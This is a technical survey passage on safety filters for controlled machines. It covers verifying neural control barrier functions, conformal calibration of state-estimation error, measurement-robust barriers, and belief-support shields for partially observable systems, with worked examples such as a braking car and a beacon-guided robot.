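The program first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then tries a single pass of bound propagation, and splits the box only if both fail. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. The result is a proof, a counterexample that engineers can add to the training data, or "unknown" if time runs out. Engineers can include bounded disturbances as extra input variables, which adds dimensions to the box.

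Barrier functions are harder to verify than ordinary network outputs because dB/dt contains the network's gradient multiplied by the dynamics. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) derives linear bounds for these gradients and products, and splits the state space into triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. The method verified networks for six systems with two to four state variables, using a graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory. The largest network, with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, took 145 seconds. The slowest proof, for a network with only two layers of 64 units, examined about 3 million regions and took 36 minutes. On the two problems that the satisfiability solver dReal completed, the new method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds.

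Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations*, tighten the gradient bounds using the analytical properties of smooth units such as tanh. Networks built from max(0, y) units are linear within each of many regions, but they have kinks between regions where the gradient does not exist. Ren, Xue and colleagues, in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, prove that, for a system with a fixed controller, the safe set is invariant exactly when the motion never points outward along the piece of boundary in any region. A violation in any region therefore proves that the set is not invariant. Their algorithm finds one region that the boundary crosses, then moves from neighbour to neighbour until it has listed all such regions.

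These proofs cover every state in the checked region, including those that random tests would almost never hit, but they hold only for the equations given to the verifier. They also assume the controller can adjust its action continuously, so a filter that acts ten times a second needs an extra margin for what happens between decisions.

### Repairing the function where it fails

When a proof fails, engineers can retrain the network or correct its values directly. Tonkens and colleagues correct the values with a local Hamilton-Jacobi update, which can at first skip grid points near the boundary that a verifier has already certified.

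After each round, the program needs to recheck only the points whose values changed and their neighbours, because the solver estimates the gradient at a point from values at nearby points. If none of those values has changed, the point still satisfies the condition. Tonkens and colleagues prove a guarantee for the repaired set, but it holds only once the process has converged, because until then further rounds may remove points.

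For adaptive cruise control, repairing a value function that contained artificial errors took 0.85% of the updates of a full grid computation, and the failure rate fell from 51% to zero in 100 test runs. For the quadcopter with six state variables, the repair took about 16 million updates instead of 1.6 billion. The share of unsafe flights fell from 2.3% to 0.5% with the neural controller and from 57.3% to 0.7% with the linear one.

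Recomputing the full value function on the same coarse grid left 6.1% and 16.2% of flights unsafe. In theory, full recomputation and local repair should give the same set, so the grid was too coarse to use the theorem to predict behaviour between grid points. Tonkens and colleagues suggest covering those points by adding a disturbance proportional to the grid spacing, much as Liniger and Lygeros do for rounding errors. They estimate that local repair makes one or two more state variables computationally feasible. The repair can only lower values, so it corrects false-safe errors but cannot restore safe states that the network misclassified as unsafe.

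### From sampled states to visited states

The methods give guarantees about different things, and each depends on its own assumptions.

| Method | What it establishes | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Testing random states | A bound on the share of states from which the backup policy fails | Independent draws from the distribution of interest; an accurate simulator |
| Conformal calibration | A bound on the chance of an error in a new case, averaged over calibration sets | New cases exchangeable with the calibration cases |
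| Testing whole runs | A bound on the share of runs that fail | The same filter, controller, starting conditions and run length in use |
| Formal proof | The safety condition at every state in a region | Correct equations and disturbance bounds |
| Local repair | The safety condition at every grid point | Correct equations; a sufficiently fine grid |

A bound on the share of bad states is a poor guide to how often a filtered machine will reach them. Suppose an engineer samples the braking car's states uniformly, with distances up to 100 m and speeds up to 20 m/s, and V̂ is 5 cm too high everywhere. The violations form a strip 5 cm wide along the boundary of the kernel, about 0.06% of the claimed kernel, so a certificate that fewer than 0.1% of the states are violations would be correct.

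If a controller drives the car at the wall, a filter that chooses the closest acceptable action brakes just hard enough to bring the car to the learned boundary, which is the outer edge of the strip. From there, the car hits the wall at 0.7 m/s on every run, even with full braking.

The test samples the states at which the backup policy takes over, but in use the task controller determines where this happens. If the filtered machine visits no region more than C times as often as the sampler does, the share of violations among visited states is at most C times the certified share. With a certified share of 0.001, this bound reaches 1 when C is 1,000, and so rules nothing out. A controller that stays near the boundary of the kernel can easily push C past 1,000, because that region is such a small part of the state space.

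For the six-variable quadcopter, repair removed about one eighth of the grid points that the learned function had labelled safe. That share does not depend on the controller, but in flight 0.4% of the states visited with the neural controller were unsafe, and 38.6% with the linear one.

Engineers can avoid this mismatch by sampling whole runs of the filtered system. If 13,800 independent runs contain no failure, the failure rate per run is below 0.001 with the same confidence as before. The result applies only to the controller and filter they tested. If they raise the threshold after seeing failures, the filter intervenes earlier and the machine visits different states, so they must collect new runs.

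## Filtering on a state estimate with a bounded error

Suppose the braking car's sensors can be wrong by up to 1 m in distance and 0.5 m/s in speed. When they show 10 m/s, the car may be travelling at 10.5 m/s and need about 11 m to stop. The wall may also be 1 m closer than it appears. The filter must therefore require an estimated distance of about 12 m instead of 10 m. At 20 m/s, the same errors raise the requirement from 40 m to about 43 m.

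This correction is enough for the car because full braking is the best response to every state within the error bounds. On other machines, the best response may depend on which of those states is the true one.

### Measurement-robust barriers

Many machines respond linearly to their control inputs, so the rate of change of a barrier function B has the form F(x) + G(x)u, where F is the rate of change without any input and G is the effect of each unit of input. The barrier condition is F(x) + G(x)u + αB(x) ≥ 0. A filter that has only an estimate x̂, within a distance r of the true state x, cannot check this condition directly.

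Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, check it at the estimate and subtract the most that the error could matter:

F(x̂) + G(x̂)u + αB(x̂) − r(L_F + αL_B + L_G|u|) ≥ 0.

The constants L_F, L_B and L_G bound how much each function changes per unit of distance between states. Moving from x̂ to x can lower the first three terms by at most rL_F, rL_G|u| and rαL_B. If the inequality holds at the estimate, the ordinary condition therefore holds at the true state. The penalty grows with the input because a larger input magnifies any error in its predicted effect.

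Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway. A regression model, trained on 800 labelled camera images, estimated its position and tilt. The Segway tilted beyond its limits with an ordinary barrier filter but stayed within them with the robust filter, which assumed an error bound of r = 0.2. The largest estimation error during the robust run was 0.201, slightly above that bound, so the theorem did not strictly cover that run.

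The method also shows where a perception model needs more training data, because some states tolerate larger errors than others. In the learning model that Dean and colleagues use, the error from noisy labels shrinks with the square root of the number of nearby training images. A region that tolerates half as much of this error therefore needs four times as many images.

Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, combined the robust condition with a simulated backup policy and tested it on a real Segway that was not allowed to travel more than 2 m forward. They used motion-capture recordings to bound the error of its camera-based position estimate at 0.4 m, then drove it forward at 1 m/s. With the ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed within the limit, but the true position crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the robust filter, both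 positions stayed within it. The experiment shows that the method can run on real hardware at 250 decisions per second, but a single comparison gives little evidence about failure rates. Some of the constants L were also estimates rather than proven bounds, because they came from the steepest slopes found at sampled states.

### When no input suits every possible state

A stronger input helps only if its benefit grows faster than its penalty, which requires |G(x̂)| > rL_G. Otherwise the best input is none at all, and the robust condition can hold only if

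F(x̂) + αB(x̂) ≥ r(L_F + αL_B).

If this fails too, no input satisfies the condition. Dean and colleagues add a slack variable that lets the program return an input anyway, but the guarantee does not hold for that input.

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2026), in *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty*, give a simple example. A number x must stay between −1 and 1, and it changes at the rate x + u, so without control it drifts away from zero. With B = 1 − x² and α = 1, the barrier condition is

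1 − 3x² − 2xu ≥ 0.

Suppose the estimate is 0 and can be wrong by up to 0.6. The filter must push left with u at most −0.07 if x is 0.6, and right with u at least 0.07 if x is −0.6. No input satisfies both conditions, even though the estimate is at the centre of the safe set, where B is largest.

The constants L further reduce the error that the filter can tolerate. When the estimate is 0, an input of zero satisfies the barrier condition for every possible x if the error is at most 0.58. The measurement-robust condition, with L_F = 4 and L_B = 2, fails at an error of 0.17 because it uses the steepness of F and B at the edge for points near zero as well. Raising α lets B fall faster in the middle, so the filter can tolerate larger errors. With α = 10, the 0.58 limit rises to 0.91.

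Even an exact check at each decision does not ensure that a safe input will exist at the next one. In another example from Nanayakkara and colleagues, a system with two state variables must stay outside an ellipse, and each variable is known to within 0.5. The filter used an exact method that finds a common safe input whenever one exists. From several starting points, the system still moved into a region where none existed. A set that is controlled invariant when the controller knows the state may therefore not be when the controller has only an estimate.

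They add a second barrier function that keeps the system on one side of the ellipse, where a push in one direction always moves the system away from it. The system can then stay safe however large the error is, but it loses about half of its original safe set. The proof assumes that the controller can push as hard as necessary.

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* builds a barrier without knowing the error bound. It requires F + Gu + αB to be at least c₁|G| + c₂|G|² instead of zero, which adds a larger margin where a wrong input would do more damage. The original safe set then stays invariant under small estimation errors, and the invariant set grows gradually with larger ones. In a simulation, a robot had to stay in a corridor while following a path that led partly outside it. An ordinary barrier failed with errors as small as 0.1. With c₁ = c₂ = 2, the robot stayed safe but kept near the middle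 of the corridor instead of following the path. Raising the constants further can reduce the error that the filter tolerates, because its actions then change sharply with small changes in the estimate.

### Designing the observer and the filter together

An observer is a program that updates the state estimate from a model and new measurements. If a car measures only distance, for example, its observer must infer speed from how the distance changes. In *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions*, Agrawal and Panagou (2022) point out that many sensors measure only part of the state, whereas Dean and colleagues assume that each measurement determines the state uniquely. Agrawal and Panagou propose two designs.

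The first method uses an observer whose error has a known bound M(t) that never grows. The filter keeps B(x̂) at or above L_B M(t), so B is at least zero at the true state. The filter can therefore become less restrictive as the estimate improves. If M shrinks at a relative rate of at least α, the filter can omit the terms containing M and enforce only the ordinary barrier condition at the estimate. The initial estimate must still satisfy B(x̂) ≥ L_B M(0), and persistent noise eventually stops M from shrinking that fast.

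The second design needs only an observer that supplies a bounded set containing the true state. At each moment, the filter searches for one input that satisfies the barrier condition at every state in the set. Agrawal and Panagou make this search easy by assuming that each input affects B in the same direction throughout the set. The car example meets this assumption because braking always helps, but the drifting number doesn't, because a push to the right helps on one side of zero and hurts on the other.

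They tested the second design on a small quadcopter that had to fly a figure of eight without hitting a barrier blocking part of the path. With an ordinary safety filter, the quadcopter slowed down near the barrier but still crashed, while with the new filter it stayed clear. However, the set of possible states came from the 99.8% confidence interval of a Kalman filter, and the theorem requires the true state to be in the set at all times.

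Jagabathula, Basu and Jagtap (2025), in *Neural Network-based Co-design of Output-Feedback Control Barrier Function and Observer*, train the observer, the controller and the barrier function together. Their barrier B(x, x̂) depends on both the true state and the estimate, while the controller receives only the estimate. Training aims for three properties:

- B is at least zero for every pair of a state and an estimate in the starting region.
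- B is negative for every pair in which the true state is unsafe or the estimate has left its permitted range.
- The barrier condition holds for every pair, using the action the controller would take at that estimate.

If all three conditions hold, the machine stays safe. Nobody has to supply an error bound in advance, because the set where B ≥ 0 limits which errors can occur with each estimate. In a simulation of an electric motor with a speed sensor but no current sensor, the controller kept the motor safe even though the estimates did not converge to the true state.

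To extend the properties from sampled pairs to all pairs, the program checks that they hold at the samples by a margin. For a pendulum, every pair was within 0.0193 of a sample, and the conditions could change by at most 2.776 per unit of distance, so they could worsen by about 0.0536 between samples. The margin was 0.0538, which leaves little tolerance for numerical error, especially as Jagabathula and colleagues accept a remaining training loss of up to 0.0001.

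Sampling pairs also doubles the number of variables. Training took about 2.5 hours for systems with two state variables and 5.5 hours for one with three. The result is a complete controller rather than a filter for another controller, because checking that controller's actions against B(x, x̂) would require the true state.

### Calibrating the error on whole runs

All these guarantees except the last need a bound on the estimation error, and a worst-case bound may be very large. *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) instead uses conformal calibration to obtain a bound from data.

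The method starts with calibration rollouts, runs of the system in which both the true state and the estimate are recorded. The score of a rollout is its largest estimation error at any sampling time. From these scores, the conformal lemma gives a quantile q such that the error in a new rollout stays within q at every sampling time with probability at least 1 − δ. Errors within a rollout may depend on one another, because each rollout counts as a single data point.

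The radius covers only the sampling times, so the method next bounds how much the error can grow between them. Suppose the error changes at a rate of at most L times its current size plus a constant w. Grönwall's inequality, which bounds any quantity with such a growth limit, then gives a radius of

r(τ) = q e^(Lτ) + (w/L)(e^(Lτ) − 1)

at time τ after a sample, or q + wτ if L is zero. At the next sample, the radius returns to q.

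The filter then replaces the safety margin l with the smallest margin that any state within this radius could have:

l_δ(x̂, t) = min over errors e with |e| ≤ r of l(x̂ + e).

For a robot avoiding obstacles, this has the same effect as making every obstacle larger by r.

The last step is to solve a Hamilton-Jacobi problem for the estimate instead of the true state. The estimate moves partly as the model predicts and partly because new measurements correct it. The controller cannot foresee these corrections, so the method treats them as an adversarial disturbance ŵ. Its bound is the observer's sensitivity to measurement errors, multiplied by the largest possible difference between the actual and the predicted measurement. If f̂ describes how the estimate moves, the value function B satisfies

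min{ l_δ − B, ∂B/∂t + H + αB } = 0, with B(x̂, T) = l_δ(x̂, T),

where

H = max over u, min over ŵ, of ∇B · f̂(x̂, u, ŵ).

Apart from the tightened margin and the new dynamics, this equation differs from the standard one by the term αB. It comes from multiplying the margin at each later time s by e^(α(s−t)) before taking the minimum. This factor is positive, so it doesn't change which states have a non-negative value, but it gives B a barrier function's gradual approach to the boundary. Jahanshahi and Chen call the result a partially observable control barrier-value function. It has as many variables as the ordinary value function, so it doesn't need a larger grid.

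The theorem covers a fixed period from 0 to T. Suppose the true state starts in the constraint set, the estimate starts where B ≥ 0, and the filter always applies an action that satisfies the barrier condition for B. Then the true state stays in the constraint set throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. In the proof, the filter keeps B at or above zero, so the tightened margin l_δ is also at least zero. The true margin is at least l_δ as long as the error stays within its radius.

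### The obstacle case study

Jahanshahi and Chen tested the method on a simulated vehicle that moves in a plane among circular obstacles of radius 2. Its state consists of two positions and two velocities, but it measures only the positions, with noise of up to 0.1 on each axis. With 500 calibration rollouts and δ = 0.05, the radius q is the 476th smallest score, which was 0.0742. The value function covered five seconds.

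In the run they show, the vehicle passes through the gap between the enlarged obstacles and reaches its goal. They report that the vehicle stayed safe more often than the guaranteed 95%, but they do not say how many tests they ran.

Some of the published constants are too small for the system in the case study. With L = 0 and w = 0.0146, the radius grows by only 0.0003 over a sampling interval of 0.02 seconds. But the observer multiplies the position noise by 2, so noise alone can change the position error at a rate of 0.2 on each axis. A bound that allows for this and the other disturbances adds about 0.01 to the radius. The noise bound of 0.1315 is also slightly low, because noise of 0.1 on both axes has a size of 0.141. The theorem therefore does not apply to the case study with the published values, though correcting them would enlarge the obstacles only a little.

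The calibrated radius also depends on the noise being random. In the rollouts, Jahanshahi and Chen drew the noise from a uniform distribution, so much of it averaged out. If the sensor instead read 0.1 too high on both axes throughout, which is within the stated limits, the estimate would settle about 0.14 from the true position, almost twice the radius. The theorem does not cover this case because the run would not be exchangeable with the calibration runs.

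### Calibration runs and real runs

Calibration requires the true states, at least offline. A laboratory can get them from motion capture, as Cosner and colleagues did, and a car maker can put better instruments on a test track. The calibrated radius applies to driving in conditions that resemble those on the test track.

A time limit of five seconds is short for most machines. An hour contains 720 such periods, and a 5% failure probability in each gives no useful bound for the hour. Engineers can calibrate on longer rollouts, but this can only increase the radius, because the score is the largest error in a rollout.

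Exchangeability is harder to ensure, because the filter influences where the robot goes. Suppose a camera is less accurate in narrow passages. A cautious filter keeps the robot out of them, so the calibration errors are small. Calibrating on these errors gives a smaller radius, which makes the filter less cautious. The robot then enters the passages, where the errors exceed the radius.

Jahanshahi and Chen therefore collect the rollouts with the filter already running and repeat the calibration until the radius stabilizes, though they do not prove that it always will. In their case study, the filter cannot affect the estimation error, because the input moves the true state and the estimate in the same way and cancels out. So the simulation does not test this part of the method. A more cautious procedure would be to fix the radius first, collect new rollouts with the resulting filter, and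 use that filter only if the new quantile is no larger than the radius.

Other researchers allow for the change explicitly:

- *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) enlarges the radius at every policy update, in proportion to the size of the change.
- *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) calibrates each region of the state space separately. It enlarges each bound according to the size of the region, on the assumption that errors vary gradually between neighbouring states.
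- *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts from a policy already known to be safe and limits the density ratio between the new policy and the safe one.

Each of these needs some limit on how far behaviour or errors can shift. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) applies adaptive conformal inference to learned filters. This method works even when the distribution shifts. After each prediction, it adjusts the error level according to whether the prediction was wrong. But the adjustment requires the correct answer soon after each prediction, and the true state may never be available to a machine that relies on an estimate.

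### Two separate possibilities

A single radius describes the uncertainty badly when the history leaves two possibilities that are far apart. Suppose a pedestrian is standing at either the left or the right edge of a road, 3 m from the centre, and the car's sensors cannot distinguish the two cases. Driving along the centre is safe in both. If the estimate is the midpoint, the radius must be 3 m to cover both edges, so the filter also guards against a pedestrian in the middle of the road and stops the car, even though the sensors have ruled out that position.

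Suppose instead that the observer picks one side, and that it picks the wrong one in 4% of calibration rollouts and is accurate to a few centimetres in the rest. With δ = 0.05 and 500 rollouts, the quantile leaves out the 20 wrong ones, so the radius is a few centimetres. If the observer places the pedestrian on the left, the filter lets the car pass on the far right, and in 4% of cases the pedestrian is there. If the observer is wrong in 6% of rollouts, the radius rises to 6 m and the filter blocks the road again. The 95% guarantee holds in both cases, but neither filter takes the safe route along the centre, because that requires a set with two separate parts.

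## Filtering on the set of states the history allows

The belief support, unlike an error radius, can consist of separate parts, so a filter that uses the support can let the car pass between the pedestrian's two possible positions.

### Updating the belief support

The filter updates the support after every action and observation. If B is the current support, u the action and o the next observation, the new support is

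B(u, o) = {x′ : some x in B can move to x′ under u, and x′ can produce o}.

For example, suppose a robot in a corridor of numbered cells is in cell 3 or 4, and each move to the right takes it one or two cells. After one move, it could be in cell 4, 5 or 6. Cell 5 contains a lamp, which the robot detects only when it is in that cell. If the robot detects the lamp, the support shrinks to {5}. Otherwise the support is {4, 6}, with a gap in the middle.

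The update requires a list of possible transitions and observations, but not their probabilities. If the list is complete and the support contains the true state at the start, the support will always contain it, because each update keeps every state that could have followed.

### The kernel over sets of states

To find the supports from which a controller can avoid failure, one can run the grid elimination algorithm on sets of states instead of single states. Let C⁰ contain every non-empty set of states within the constraint set K. Round n + 1 then computes

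Cⁿ⁺¹ = {B in Cⁿ : for some action u, B(u, o) is in Cⁿ for every observation o that can follow}.

The controller acts before it receives the next observation, so one action must work for every state in B. Its later actions can depend on what it observes. A system with finitely many states has finitely many supports, so the deletion must end. The filter then allows an action only if every possible observation leads to a surviving set.

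Every non-empty subset of a surviving set also survives, because the same actions work for it and lead to subsets of surviving sets. A program therefore needs to store only the largest surviving sets. But the union of two surviving sets may not survive, even though a union of controlled invariant sets is always controlled invariant.

Suppose an obstacle blocks either the left or the right lane of a two-lane road, and a car is driving along the centre line at 10 m/s. The car needs 10 m to stop, but it can swerve into the free lane from as close as 6 m. At 8 m, both possible states are in the viability kernel because the car can still swerve into the free lane. But if the sensors cannot tell which lane is blocked, no action is safe in both cases, because each swerve hits the obstacle in one case and braking hits it in both.

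A filter that checks each possible state separately misses this problem. At 10.5 m, the controller proposes holding speed, which would put the car at 9.5 m a tenth of a second later. The car could still swerve in time from there in either case, so the filter finds both next states viable and allows the action. The car is then too close to stop, and the sensors still do not show which way to swerve.

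Whether a set survives also depends on what the sensors will show later. If the camera reveals the obstacle's lane at 8 m, the two-state set at 9.5 m survives, because the car can keep driving until the camera shows which way to swerve. If the camera reveals the lane only at 5 m, it is by then too late to swerve, so the car must start braking by 10 m.

The value of a support is the largest margin that a single policy, acting only on observations, can guarantee for every state in the support. This value can never exceed the lowest V(x) among those states, and it equals that minimum if the same policy is best for all of them. In the obstacle example, the value is below the minimum.

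The car on a road with unknown grip is an easier case, because full braking is best on both roads. If the slippery state is viable, full braking keeps the car safe in both states of the support {dry, slippery}, so the filter can use the lowest V(x) in the support.

Braking can also shrink the support. If the car brakes fully for a tenth of a second at 10 m/s, its speed falls to 9.5 m/s on a dry road and 9.8 m/s on a slippery one. A speedometer that can detect this difference reveals the grip. On a dry road, the required stopping distance then drops from 25 m to about 9 m. The car must do this test while it still has enough room to stop on a slippery road.

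### Shields for partially observable Markov decision processes

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a model with hidden states and probabilistic transitions and observations. A belief is a probability distribution over the states, and its support is the set of states with positive probability. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses supports to build shields for POMDPs with finitely many states. These shields keep a learning program out of failure states and out of states from which it could no longer be sure of reaching a target.

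They use an earlier theorem by Junges, Jansen and Seshia: if some policy avoids failure and reaches the target with probability one from a given belief, the same is possible from every belief with the same support. A run that ends in failure has positive probability only if it starts in the support and each of its transitions is possible, so changing the probabilities within the support cannot create such a run. The probability of reaching the target is an average over the starting states, weighted by the belief. It equals one only if the target is reached with probability one from every state in the support, so the sizes of the weights do not matter.

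The shield lists the permitted actions for each safe support. At every step of training, the program updates the support, looks up the permitted actions and blocks the rest. The learning algorithm chooses among the permitted actions and can receive the support as an input. The shield cannot force the program to reach the target. If the program keeps trying every permitted action, it will reach it with probability one, but there is no limit on how long this takes.

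Carr and colleagues tested the shields on six simulated grid tasks with between 37 and 5,976 states. Computing a shield took between 2 and 167 seconds. The table gives the average number of episodes with a violation for one learning algorithm, REINFORCE, over 5,000 episodes.

| Setting | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
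| Shield phased out gradually after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the theorem, because the shield had a correct list of the simulator's transitions and observations. The experiment therefore does not test the shield with an imperfect model. It also shows that shielding can speed up learning. In one task, a robot must cross a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it is. When it chose actions at random without the shield, it fell into a trap after about 12 steps. With the shield, it still chose at random but reached the exit after about 47 steps.

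Giving the learning program the support without the shield did not make it safe. At one point in the maze, when the robot could have been in either of two columns, its network estimated the value of going south at 784, the highest of the four directions. The robot went south twice and hit a trap. When the support contained only the more dangerous column, the same network's estimate for going south was −456. With both columns in the support, a likely gain in one had outweighed a possible crash in the other, which a shield does not allow.

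The shield is equally strict when the risk is tiny. In a task where the agent must evade a faster robot, the shield blocks moves that would very rarely cause a collision, and it improved learning only slightly. The agent can sometimes reduce its uncertainty instead of retreating. For example, at one step the shield blocked moves south and east, and the agent used its turn to scan the grid. In another task, where a rover must reach its goal without running out of fuel, the rover did better without the shield when episodes were very short, because the shield kept sending it back to recharge.

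### The number of supports

A system with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states, which is 1,048,575 for 20 states and about 137 billion for the 37 states of the maze. Carr and colleagues avoid listing them all by using a satisfiability solver, but the computation still grows exponentially in the worst case.

In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide the state space into parts, such as the four quadrants of a maze, and compute a shield for each. Each part also includes the states just outside it that the system can reach in one step, and the computation treats these as endpoints. During use, the program splits the current support among the parts and permits an action only if all the smaller shields permit it.

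Solving a 257-state maze in parts reduced the computing time from 6,314 to 1,504 seconds. A 401-state maze took 1,605 seconds in parts, while solving it whole exceeded the limit of 100,000 seconds. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu describe the improvement as two orders of magnitude in problem size, but in the results they list, the largest problem solved in parts (49,235 states) is about five times the size of the largest solved whole (10,368 states). The combined shields also prevented all violations, but 75% of runs succeeded during learning, compared with 90% for a single shield.

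This method can leave the system with no permitted action. In the obstacle example, suppose one part contains the state with the obstacle on the left and another part contains the state with the obstacle on the right. Each shield then receives a single state and permits only the swerve that is safe there, so the two shields have no permitted action in common. The paper's theorem proves that permitted actions never lead to failure, but not that a permitted action always exists, so a designer who divides the state space needs to check that separately.

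### Remembering one number

When the state includes real-valued quantities such as altitude, there are infinitely many supports, so they can't all be listed. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* shows that a few remembered numbers can sometimes describe all the supports that matter.

In the paper's main example, a robot flies towards a wall at horizontal position 7. The wall has two doors, one between altitudes 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. The robot starts at position 0, at an unknown altitude between 0 and 6. At each step it moves forward by 1 and can change its altitude by up to 1. It always observes its horizontal position but receives only one altitude reading, from a beacon at position 1. That reading is either 1 too high or 1 too low, and the robot never learns which.

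The robot can still get through the wall safely. It stores the beacon reading as a number w and adds each later change in altitude to it, so its true altitude is either w − 1 or w + 1. If it steers w to a value between 1 and 2, the lower possible altitude is inside the lower door and the higher one is inside the upper door. The robot flies level before the beacon, so the reading is between −1 and 7. Its six remaining moves are enough to bring any such reading to 1.5.

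A strategy that uses only the current observation cannot work. After the beacon, that observation is just the horizontal position, so the robot's last five moves, and their sum c, must be the same whatever the beacon showed. Only the move at the beacon, a change of at most 1, can depend on the reading z. To end with w between 1 and 2, the robot therefore needs z + c to be between 0 and 3. But the readings that leave both altitudes possible cover a range of length 4, so z + c falls outside those limits for some of them.

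Treating w as an estimate with an error radius also fails here. Even when w is 1.5, an error of up to 1 means the filter must allow for every altitude from 0.5 to 2.5, including those of the solid wall between the doors.

The paper's program, Verena, finds such memory variables automatically:

1. It derives a formula for the support after every history of up to h steps, leaving out histories from which no strategy can stay safe up to step h.
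2. It groups formulas that differ only in their constants and replaces those constants with memory variables. In the beacon example, readings of 1.5 and 2.5 give the same formula with different numbers, which become the variable w.
3. It runs the elimination algorithm on the memory values. A value survives if some action works for every possible observation, meaning that another surviving value covers all the states that could result.
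4. If no surviving value covers all the initial states, it increases h and starts again.

In step 3, a memory value may describe a larger set than the exact support, as long as every state in it is acceptable. For the beacon robot at position p between 1 and 6, the surviving values satisfy p − 6 < w < 9 − p. A filter could use this result directly. For example, at position 5 with w = 3, the robot must descend, because w has to be below 3 at position 6. A learned encoder also compresses the history, but without a formula for the states that each value represents.

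Verena solved 29 of 30 test problems in drone control, robot navigation, spacecraft landing and network congestion control, with a median time of 15.6 seconds. The one failure was a congestion problem. In 10 of the 30 problems no safe strategy exists, and solving them means proving that none exists.

The paper also reports tests of simpler versions of the program on 45 problems, including 15 with a finite choice of actions. The full program solved 44. A version that stored only the last two or three observations solved 27. Another version skipped the elimination and accepted every memory value that described a nonempty set of states, all acceptable. It solved only 15, partly because failure can be unavoidable even when every state in the set is acceptable.

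The memory a program needs also depends on when observations arrive. In two of the congestion problems, a sender tries successively higher data rates to find the unknown capacity of a network, and must not exceed it by more than one unit. If the sender learns immediately whether data was lost, it needs to remember only a lower and an upper bound on the capacity. If the report arrives one step late, it must also remember the rate it has tried but not yet heard about. Verena found a suitable memory in both cases.

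The method is not guaranteed to finish, because the general problem is undecidable. The current version also handles only linear arithmetic, so it could not directly use the braking car's formula, which contains v².

### When some risk is unavoidable

Many models of sensors and motion use Gaussian noise, which can take any value. The set of states the history allows then includes every state, so no action is safe for all of them. The filter has to limit the probability of failure instead.

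In *Approximate Safety Verification and Control of Partially Observable Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Lesser and Oishi (2014) compute the highest probability with which a controller can keep the system in K for N steps. They use an information state σ, which gives the joint probability of each current state and the event that all earlier states were in K. Each update carries forward only the part of σ that lies in K. An ordinary belief about the current state is not enough, because the system may have left K and returned, and the run has then failed even though the current state is in K.

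The calculation compares conditional plans, which specify an action for now and a further plan for each possible observation. A plan's value for σ is the weighted sum of its probabilities of staying safe from each starting state, and the best value is the maximum over all plans. In the obstacle example at 8 m, swerving away from the obstacle succeeds. If the obstacle is on the left with probability 0.7, the best plan is to swerve right, which is safe with probability 0.7. If the obstacle is equally likely to be on either side, no plan does better than 0.5, even though a controller that could see the obstacle would always succeed.

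With two actions and three possible observations, there are 2 plans for one step, 16 for two, 8,192 for three and about 1.1 trillion for four, so Lesser and Oishi keep only the plans that are best for a sample of information states. The maximum over fewer plans cannot be higher than the maximum over all of them, so the result is a lower bound on the best probability of staying safe. Grouping similar observations, if done carefully, also cannot raise the result.

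This lower bound applies to a simplified model. One version replaces the continuous states with a grid, and another approximates the boundary of K with a sum of Gaussian curves. Either simplification can make the computed probability too high or too low. Lesser and Oishi bound the grid error by a constant times the number of steps and the cell size. If the computation gives 0.97 and the grid error is at most 0.02, the best achievable probability is at least 0.95.

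*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) applies control barrier functions to beliefs so that the safety filter can run in real time. A particle filter represents the belief as many possible states, called particles. Each particle moves according to the dynamics, and after a measurement the particle filter resamples the particles, favouring those that fit the measurement best. The barrier function takes the positions of all the particles as input. Because the control still enters the dynamics linearly, the safety filter can find an acceptable action by solving a small optimization problem, even when the belief consists of more than 10,000 numbers.

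Earlier filters of this kind limited the risk at each instant, but small risks can add up over a run. Vahs and colleagues instead aim to limit the probability of failure over a whole finite period.

Vahs and colleagues use conformal calibration with the particles in place of recorded calibration data. For example, suppose there are 999 particles and the filter measures each one's distance from their mean. If the particles are independent draws from the true belief, the true state is within the 950th smallest distance of the mean with probability at least 95%. They acknowledge that this assumption holds only as the number of particles grows. Resampling copies some particles and discards others, so the particles in a finite set are not independent.

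A safety filter can keep a robot from moving when its state is uncertain, but it does not make the robot gather information. Vahs and colleagues add a separate controller that reduces uncertainty, whose actions the filter also checks. They tested the system on a floating robot whose starting position was unknown and which located itself by bumping into walls. In their experiments, the system was safer and completed its tasks more often than existing methods that plan movement, safety and information gathering in a single search.

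### When the model is wrong

Filters that use supports tolerate wrong probabilities, as long as the model correctly identifies which events are possible. Carr, Junges and colleagues prove that a shield against failure remains valid even if the model includes transitions that never occur. Such transitions can only enlarge the support and make the shield more restrictive. If the shield must also preserve a route to a target, the model must include exactly the transitions that can occur, because the route might otherwise depend on one that does not exist.

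A transition missing from the model is more dangerous. Suppose the corridor robot can occasionally slide three cells, but the model allows only one or two. After a move from cell 3 or 4, the filter's set contains cells 4, 5 and 6, but the robot may be in cell 7. If cell 7 looks the same as the others, the observation doesn't reveal the error, and the filter keeps choosing actions that are safe from the cells in its set but may be unsafe from the robot's actual cell.

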